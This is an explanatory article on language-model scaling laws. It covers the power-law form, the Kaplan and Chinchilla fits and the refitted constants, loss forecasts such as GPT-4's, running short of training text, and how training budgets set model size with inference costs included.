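# Forecasting language models from scaling laws: what they predict about size, capability, commercial timing and product form

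## What a scaling law is, and what forecasters ask of it

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a language model's average prediction error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on, or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit the curve to small, cheap models and extend it to large, expensive ones. This works well for prediction error, but most people outside a laboratory care more about how large the next model will be, what it will be able to do, when it will earn money, and whether it will reach them as a chatbot, a coding tool or something else. A forecaster has to add assumptions to the curve to answer most of these questions.

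### The basic quantities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If the text is "two plus two equals" and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct next token, "four", its error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With a probability of 0.9 the error would be 0.11, and with 0.01 it would be 4.6. The model's loss is the average of this error over a large body of text, so lower is better. A loss of 2 nats per token is equivalent to guessing evenly among about seven tokens each time.

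The sum is an example Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likes to use. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 episode of Patel's podcast, Patel asked him when he had settled on language as the material for large models. Amodei answered that a model can't predict the next word well without solving the problems the text contains. Some of these problems are sums, and others resemble the test for children in which Chuck takes an object out of a room while Mary isn't looking and the child has to say what Mary thinks.

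A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and model size is the number of parameters. The example model has 1 billion. In pretraining, the first stage, its developer runs 20 billion tokens of text through it and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to calculate the adjustment. The training compute is $6 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \times 10^{10} = 1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

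The next stage is post-training, in which the developer might show the model worked sums or reward it for correct totals. The second method is called reinforcement learning. Once the model is in use, answering questions takes inference compute, at roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A ten-token answer from the example model takes $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, and writing out 10,000 tokens of reasoning first makes the total about a thousand times larger. A tester can measure how well the model adds with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, the tasks could be a thousand sums, and the score could be the share that the model gets right.

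### What a power law looks like

Most scaling laws are power laws. In a common form,

$$L(x) = E + \frac{A}{x^{\alpha}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $x$ is whatever the developer increases (parameters, tokens or compute), and $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are numbers that come out of the fit. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scaling removes, because text is never fully predictable. The other term is the reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in $x$ cuts it by the same fraction.

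As an example with invented numbers, suppose the irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, the reducible loss is 0.8, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, so the reducible part halves with each tenfold increase in input. The total loss starts at 2.5 and falls to 2.1 with ten times the input, 1.9 with a hundred times, and 1.8 with a thousand times. Each step takes ten times as much input as the one before and lowers the loss by half as much. On logarithmic axes, however, the reducible part falls along a straight line, and most of the appeal of a scaling law is that such a line is easy to extend.

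The exponent $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured an exponent of about 0.35 for image classification and about 0.066 for models that predict the next word. At those exponents, halving the error takes about seven times as many images but about 39,000 times as much text.

### Where the laws came from, and why nobody can fully explain them

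Hestness and his colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested the best designs of the day in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that best fit each subset. This used about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power law once there was enough data to do better than guessing. Better designs lowered the curve but didn't change its slope. Existing theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, and the team had no explanation for the gap.

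Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, did the same in much greater detail for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Increasing compute tenfold cut it by about 11%, if the developer split the compute well between model size and data. These fits had no irreducible term, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that the lines would have to level off eventually. Their equations contradict each other at around $10^{12}$ parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of them must fail by that size.

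An appendix to the paper admits that, without a theory, it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted. Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, told Patel three years later that "we still don't know" why scaling works. In a November 2024 podcast, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted from a Bloomberg article, he called "scaling laws" a misnomer for "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain they would. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) goes further and suggests that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of overly restrictive fits to the data.

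Explanations for the power law disagree. The popular one is that it comes from the text. Language has a few very common patterns (nouns go with verbs) and a long tail of ever rarer ones. A model learns the common patterns first, so each further gain is harder to achieve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turned a version of this idea into a calculation for the case where data is the only bottleneck. The link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. A larger dataset has less sampling noise, so a model can detect weaker links and use context from further back. Longer context makes the next token less uncertain, with the remaining gap shrinking as $n^{-\gamma}$. Together, these relations imply that the reducible loss should fall as a power of the number of training tokens,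 with exponent $\gamma/(2\beta)$. This closely matched the results for small transformers on two datasets, one of children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles. Both datasets are tiny by commercial standards, and Cagnetta's group had to estimate $\gamma$ from trained models because measuring it directly from text is infeasible.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It attributes the exponents to features of the model: the function that turns its scores into probabilities, the crowding of many concepts into limited width, and the averaging of errors across layers. If this is right, loss falls with model size and with data at an exponent of one third almost regardless of the text, and changes in data or design alter only the coefficient $A$. Published estimates of the data exponent for one well-known family of models are 0.28 and 0.37, one below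 a third and one above. Liu and Gore call their idea a hypothesis. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives it some indirect support, since it reports power-law scaling in artificial data that contains no explicit power law.

The dispute matters when a developer changes its training data, for example by replacing half of its web text with computer code. If exponents come from the data, the old line may now have the wrong slope, and the forecast gets worse the further the line is extended. On Liu and Gore's account, the line shifts but keeps its slope. Forecasters can't yet tell which error to expect, so the safe course is to refit the curve on small models whenever the training recipe changes.

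### From a budget to a product

Suppose the developer of the example model has the money to train a much larger one and wants to build a product that checks invoices. A forecaster who starts from the budget needs many steps to predict anything about that product.

| Stage | What the forecaster has to settle |
|---|---|
| Budget | How much training compute the money buys |
| Loss and size | How many parameters and tokens to spend it on, and what loss results |
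| Benchmark score | What share of the thousand test sums the finished model gets right |
| Useful work | Whether it can check a real firm's invoices, with their misprints and missing pages |
| Date | In which year a model that good exists |
| Revenue | What firms will pay for it, and how soon |
| Product form | Whether it reaches them as a programming interface, a chatbot or an agent that works through the pile alone |

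A scaling law predicts a language model's loss and size from a given budget. It helps a little in predicting capability, because models with lower loss tend to score better on average across many tasks. It does not predict commercial timing or product form.

Scaling laws now cover less of what improves a model than they used to. The classic laws describe pretraining, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field from February of that year. A developer can therefore improve its invoice checker a good deal without changing the pretraining loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from the problem that ordinary scaling laws can't predict, from a pretraining budget, what benchmark score is within reach after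 post-training. It uses existing models to estimate a boundary near the top of the scores reached at each level of compute, then checks whether that boundary holds for later models.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable particulars

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the gap between loss and ability. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, whose smooth total doesn't reveal the particular technologies behind it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, who all worked at Anthropic and several of whom had co-written the 2020 paper, made this point their thesis in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argue that a large model's loss improves predictably with scale, but that it is hard to predict which specific abilities will appear, what people will ask of the model, and what it will produce in reply.

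The average loss can fall steadily while performance on single tasks jumps, because any one task is a tiny share of the text that a model predicts. Suppose that the answers to sums make up one token in 100,000, and that the model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 to giving it 0.9. Its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.5 nats, but its overall loss falls by only 0.000045 nats, which is too little to see on a plot. A forecaster who watches only the loss would not know that the model had learned to add. Ganguli and colleagues cite a real case of such an emergent ability. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, got under 1% of three-digit additions right at sizes below 6 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion.

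They liken this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than single days. Amodei, a co-author, made the same comparison to Patel in 2023. He said that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that while he was working on GPT-2 and GPT-3 it was very hard to foresee when models would learn arithmetic or coding. The comparison is good, but it slightly understates the difficulty of forecasting AI. A climatologist has records of many thousands of single days and can state how far a July day is likely to stray from the July average. Anyone forecasting the next large model has only a handful of earlier models to go by, and many of the abilities in question have never been tested.

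The claim about uses and harms rests on different evidence. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon found ways to make it discuss anything they liked. Ganguli and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict from a short description whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, a task they think no one should give to a language model. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. When the description included race, the model wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.21 times as often as white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

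Accuracy on this task, however, rose with model size without any sudden jump, and so did the bias. The same was true of the toxicity of the models' output, which the team measured separately. If someone had thought of the question in advance, results from small models would have at least hinted at the answer. But nobody could list all the questions in advance. A better curve might help forecasters predict the size at which a model will learn to add, but it would not help them work out which questions to ask.

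Ganguli and colleagues are more optimistic about money. They say scaling laws "de-risk" large models because a developer can work out the cost of a training run beforehand and, where some valuable output improves smoothly as the loss falls, the return as well. But they concede that it may be impossible to say which applications will succeed. The case for investing therefore depends on having many possible uses and accepting the average return across them. It also depends on valuable outputs improving as the loss falls. For that link they offer one small experiment of their own, in which language models became better at recommending things to users as they grew.

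## Forecasting the loss of a larger model

Forecasters predict a larger model's loss better than they predict any later step from budget to product. A developer trains a series of small models of increasing size, fits a curve to their final losses, and extends the curve to the size it wants to build. When the large model is finished, the developer compares its loss with the forecast. Most of the skill goes into the small models, because the forecast depends on the quality of their results.

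### Building the ladder

The best-known ladder comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They varied model size and the amount of data separately, so they could tell how much each affected the loss.

Each model on the ladder has to come close to the best loss possible at its size. That depends on settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move after each batch of text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size produced no usable curve. Trying 64 produced one that extrapolated poorly,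 and only 256 produced an accurate one. Good settings were rarer for the smallest models, with 7.9% of combinations landing near the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes every size with the same modest effort will therefore leave the smallest models furthest from their best loss, which tends to make the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

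A forecaster can test the curve with little compute before relying on it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* suggests leaving the largest of the small runs out of the fit to see whether the curve predicts them, and repeating runs from different random starting points to see how much the losses vary. *Predict before you train* (2026) gives a clear example of the whole procedure in particle physics. It fitted a curve to 136 combinations of model size and compute, then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The largest forecast error was 0.66%.

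### The formula and its constants

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula with two inputs, the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, or floor. The size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, is the extra loss from using a finite model, however much text it is trained on. The data term, $B/D^{\beta}$, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A fitting program searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses, giving outliers less weight.

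The published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart, taking size and compute from the position of each dot and loss from its colour. The constants fitted these points badly. The original paper also gave error margins so narrow that about 600,000 training runs would have been needed to justify them. One of its lead authors later confirmed that these problems arose because the fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding added to the error. Printing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

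The table gives the constants and the losses they imply, in nats per token, for three models. The smallest is the 1-billion-parameter example from the previous section. The middle one has the same number of parameters and training tokens as Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. The largest has ten times as many of each, so training it takes 100 times the compute.

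| | Original fit, as printed | Original fit, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss at 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.580 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
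| Loss at 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.814 | 1.806 | 1.886 |
| Gain from the last step | 0.123 | 0.115 | 0.088 |

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the refit predicts a loss of 1.974. This is the sum of a floor of 1.8172, a size term of $482.01/(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.3478} = 0.0815$ and a data term of $2085.43/(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.3658} = 0.0752$. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the size term falls to 0.0366, the data term to 0.0324, and the predicted loss to 1.886.

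At the smallest size, well inside the range of the ladder, the unrounded original and the refit agree to within a thousandth of a nat. They differ by 0.05 nats at Chinchilla's size and by 0.08 at ten times that. Although both were fitted to the same experiment, the refit's expected gain from the hundredfold increase in compute is 23% smaller than the original's, or 29% smaller if the forecaster uses the printed constants.

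The choice of constants matters even more to a developer aiming for a particular loss, such as 1.80. With the original constants (unrounded), reaching that loss takes about 1.5 times as much compute as the 700-billion-parameter model, but with the refit no amount of compute is enough, because 1.80 is below the lowest loss it allows.

### The GPT-4 forecast

The strongest public success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, where $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss floor, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve.

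This is a very long extrapolation. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the full range of compute on OpenAI's chart at about ten orders of magnitude, so the small runs covered roughly six and the forecast extrapolated over the other four. OpenAI prepared for this by building training methods that behave the same way at every scale. It also forecast GPT-4's success on some coding problems, which is harder to predict than loss.

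Outsiders can't repeat the check, however, because the report withholds the model's size, data and compute, and describes the accuracy as "high" without giving an error figure. The GPT-4 result is still good evidence that a developer who keeps its training recipe fixed can forecast loss far ahead. But we can't infer much from it about how often such forecasts miss, because companies are more likely to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed.

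### How the error grows

Percentage errors make loss forecasts look more accurate than they are, because most of the loss is a floor that more parameters or data can't remove. Under the refit, 1% of the loss at Chinchilla's size is 0.02 nats, about the reduction from doubling compute. At ten times the size and data, a 1% error equals the reduction from a sixfold increase in compute.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in an exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the law is extrapolated. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the standard error of each exponent at about 0.02. If $\alpha$ is off by that much and the other constants are right, the size term will be off by about 5% after a tenfold increase in parameters and 10% after a hundredfold increase.

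The floor is harder to estimate because small models' losses are so far above it that they give little information about its value. Yet it makes up nearly all of the forecast loss for a very large model. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples of 128 runs each, the curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied widely.

Lourie's team compared two designs that differ in whether the model rescales its internal numbers before each processing step ("pre-norm") or after it ("post-norm"). Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested if each design had its own loss floor, but pre-norm stayed ahead if both shared one. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right. They preferred pre-norm, partly because it did better in the tested range and partly because it was easier to tune.

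Leaving out the floor altogether, as Kaplan and colleagues did, is worse. At their rate of improvement, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss from 1.97, the refit's value at Chinchilla's size, to 1.57, which is below both estimates of the floor.

Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026), a Hoffmann-type fit predicted too high a loss for the largest models tested, which had about 1.07 billion parameters.

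### When the recipe changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the large model is built the same way as the small ones, only bigger. But developers keep changing their methods, and each change can shift the scaling curve.

Learning-rate schedules are the least obvious source of error. Developers usually reduce the learning rate during a run, which lowers the loss near the end. If a run is planned for 130 billion tokens, its loss after 30 billion will be higher than the final loss of a run planned for 30 billion, because the learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the 2020 study had used midway readings of this kind, which made short runs look worse than they were and skewed the study's advice on how to split a budget between size and data. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate properly cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%.

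A new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) changes the unit in which loss is measured. If one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes and another's average five, a model with a loss of 2 nats per token under the first predicts text as well as a model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token under the second. To compare them, a forecaster can convert both losses to bits per byte, which gives 0.72 in each case. Marin, a project that builds open models, has a tool called *perplexity gap analysis* that does this by spreading each token's loss over its bytes.

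Better designs and training methods can make an old curve far too pessimistic. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, published by the start-up Magic in September 2026, reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute. Magic then trained a better model for about $4 million and estimated that DeepSeek's recipe would have needed over $100 million to match it. These are a company's claims about its own work, but if they are roughly right, a forecast from DeepSeek's curve would have overestimated the cost by a factor of 25 or more.

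Changes in the training text may matter more than any of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only $10^{19}$ FLOP, so the ratio could be different for commercial models. They had to measure ability with easy benchmark questions, because loss on a fixed test text does not fairly compare models trained on different text. A forecaster who extends last year's loss curve will miss most of this progress, and may be unable to express it as a loss.

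One remedy is to include the mix of training text in the formula. *InfoLaw* (2026) does this with terms for text quality and repetition. It predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including some trained on mixes not used in the fit, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%. This helps developers choose among known sources of text, but it can't help much with text that nobody has collected yet.

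### Running short of text

The formula also predicts the loss if a developer can afford a larger model but can't find more text. On the refit, a model with 700 billion parameters trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.93, only about half the gain it would get with 14 trillion tokens. Even an infinitely large model would only reach 1.892 on 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly worse than the 700-billion-parameter model with 14 trillion.

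Larger models need much more training text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, for the best use of compute, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because developers had run out of internet data. Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models* discusses the talk.

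Developers can train on text written by other models or use the same text more than once. Early reports on model-written text were discouraging. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, anonymous OpenAI employees said such text had made a model code-named Orion too much like its predecessors.

Repetition is easier to study, but the original formula doesn't cover it, because none of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs went through all of their text once. A forecaster who counts a second reading as fresh text will usually be too optimistic. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a formula that allows for up to 64 passes over the same data. From models of 14 million and 30 million parameters, it forecast the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with 5% on the models in the fit, though the paper describes the curve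 as transferring "cleanly". The forecasts may be accurate enough for a developer to judge whether more text would help. They are far too coarse for forecasting the loss of a commercial model, where the whole gain from 100 times the compute may be 5%.

### Does pretraining still pay?

Doubts about pretraining grew after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says many people found the model disappointing, which seemed to confirm reports that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger training runs. But a disappointing model can still have the loss its makers expected. In a talk about GPT-4.5, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff said they could predict the test loss, and that lower loss brought greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A company can also stop building larger models even if loss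 keeps falling as predicted, because larger models cost more to run.

Sceptics continue to argue that scaling is not enough. In his 2026 post *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Gary Marcus pointed to costly models from Meta and xAI that had fallen short of the companies' hopes. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, is quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* as saying that scaling language models alone won't lead to human-level AI. These objections concern what lower loss can achieve, and they don't show that loss has stopped falling.

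The best evidence on the loss itself is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026. It reports the losses of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on code they had not been trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the latest models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took this as confirmation from inside a closed laboratory that pretraining is still improving.

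Loss declined unevenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, but a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and longer reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. So the slowdown that sceptics noticed in 2025 was real, but it ended with GPT-5.3.

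The flat stretch may be partly an artefact. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary after GPT-4, and longer tokens raise the loss per token. If the company didn't correct for this, the chart understates the progress in those years. The test text is also small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

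OpenAI's chart plots loss against date rather than compute, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but forecasters can't separate the two effects using the chart. The old curve might have held while OpenAI spent far more on compute, or it might have flattened while better methods compensated. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki also concedes nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text, so forecasters can't tell from the chart how much improvement is left.

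Magic published losses against compute, and they are less encouraging than its headline. On private code, loss fell by 0.024 bits per byte between the two smallest runs, by 0.020 at the next step and by only 0.008 at the last. The last gain was less than half the one before. If the steps are tenfold, as the run labels suggest, this is a sharper slowdown than a smooth power law would produce. Magic's results on research papers and maths problems slow down in the same way. Poor tuning of the largest run could explain all three slowdowns, but testing that would require another run at that size or larger.

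## Forecasting model size from a training budget

The loss formula also gives a model size if the forecaster knows how much training compute the developer will use. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a budget of $C$ FLOP allows any combination of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ for which $6ND = C$. The forecaster finds the combination with the lowest predicted loss and assumes that the developer will choose it, although developers now have good reasons to choose a different one.

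### Splitting the budget

Chinchilla's training budget of $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP is enough to train a model with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of text, or one with 20 billion parameters on 4.9 trillion tokens. The refitted constants from the previous section predict nearly the same loss for both, 1.992 for the larger model and 1.991 for the smaller. The larger model has too little text and the smaller one has too few parameters, so the best split lies somewhere between them.

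At the best split, moving a little compute from text to parameters lowers the size term by exactly as much as it raises the data term. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero along the line $6ND = C$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \quad \text{with} \quad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

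With the refitted constants, the exponent is $0.3658/(0.3478+0.3658) = 0.51$ and $G$ is 0.12. The forecast is a model with about 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter (people usually round this to 20). Its predicted loss is 1.974.

In the Hoffmann formula, a larger $\beta$ sends more of each budget increase to parameters, even though it means that adding text lowers the loss faster. This is because an input whose term shrinks quickly needs less growth to keep the two terms in balance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes the same apparent contradiction in the 2020 law.

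The best model beats the other two by less than 0.02 nats, about the gain from doubling compute, although their sizes differ by a factor of 14. Kaplan and colleagues also found a shallow minimum. A model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Developers can therefore depart from the best size with little extra compute, but forecasting that size is hard because small errors in the fit move the bottom of a shallow curve a long way. The original constants, fitted to the same experiment, give a best size of 41 billion parameters for Chinchilla's budget instead of 73 billion.

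### Why the 2020 rule gave such large models

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size for a training compute budget $C$ grows as $C^{0.73}$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With 1,000 times the budget, a developer following the 2020 rule would build a model about 155 times larger and train it on about 6.5 times as much text. With an exponent of 0.5, the model and the text would each grow by a factor of about 32.

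The absolute sizes differ just as much. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best size is 1.3 billion parameters times $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days ($8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP each). For Chinchilla's budget it gives about 800 billion parameters, or about 500 billion if the developer trains with the large batches Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) write in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, whereas the refit gives about 53 billion for the same compute.

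Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training Chinchilla and comparing it with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The smaller model clearly did better, but the team had only these two runs at that scale.

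Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the 2020 study's learning-rate schedules. Porian's team tested this by reproducing the 2020 set-up and correcting it one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives their exponents on one of two datasets and the growth in model size each implies.

| Set-up | Exponent | Growth in best size for 1,000 times the compute |
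|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 320 times |
| Compute of the final layer included | 0.706 | 131 times |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.602 | 64 times |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 52 times |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 31 times |

(The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.)

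The 2020 study left out the compute used by the final layer, which turns a model's internal state into a score for every possible token. This understated total compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Every run began with a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens, during which the learning rate rose to its full value. The warm-up was longer than the best training length for many small models, so they had to be trained on extra text to complete it. The batches were also too large for small models, which finished training after only a few hundred weight updates.

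All three mistakes mostly affected the smallest models, but they distorted the fit and therefore its predictions for the largest ones. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the loss but barely changed the exponent, so Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation was mostly wrong, although their rule was about right. A possible weakness is that Porian's team tuned their settings for 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio they then found to be best, though their further checks suggest this made little difference.

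Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer mostly by simulation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into numbers. These make up half of a model with about 20 million parameters but a negligible part of a very large one. Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the parameter count in the Hoffmann formula and simulated models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had used. A power law fitted to the results had an exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refit. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left the embeddings out.

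The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting alone. Porian's experiments are better evidence on this because they used much larger models and changed one thing at a time. But both papers support an exponent near 0.5 and find that the schedule matters little. The exponent is still uncertain within a range of 0.46 to 0.51, so the forecast for 1,000 times the compute is a model between 24 and 34 times larger.

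### Training past the optimum

The Hoffmann rule minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of use. Every token that a model reads or writes for a customer takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a popular model can use more compute in service than it did in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fix the loss that the developer wants and minimise the total

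$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}},$$

where $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the number of tokens the model will process for customers over its lifetime.

Their main example is a developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. With the original constants, the best training set for that size is about 620 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it is trained on about 1.33 trillion tokens.

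| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Compute in use | $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Total | $10.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |

The smaller model saves about a sixth of the total compute (Sardana's team give 17%). The compute it saves in use offsets its extra training after about 640 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, it saves over a quarter of the total.

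The best size depends heavily on expected demand. A developer who wants the quality of an optimally trained 7-billion-parameter model and expects only 100 billion tokens of use should train a 6-billion-parameter model. One who wants the quality of an optimally trained 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use should train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. A forecaster therefore has to predict how much use the developer expects, and the developer's estimate may also be wrong.

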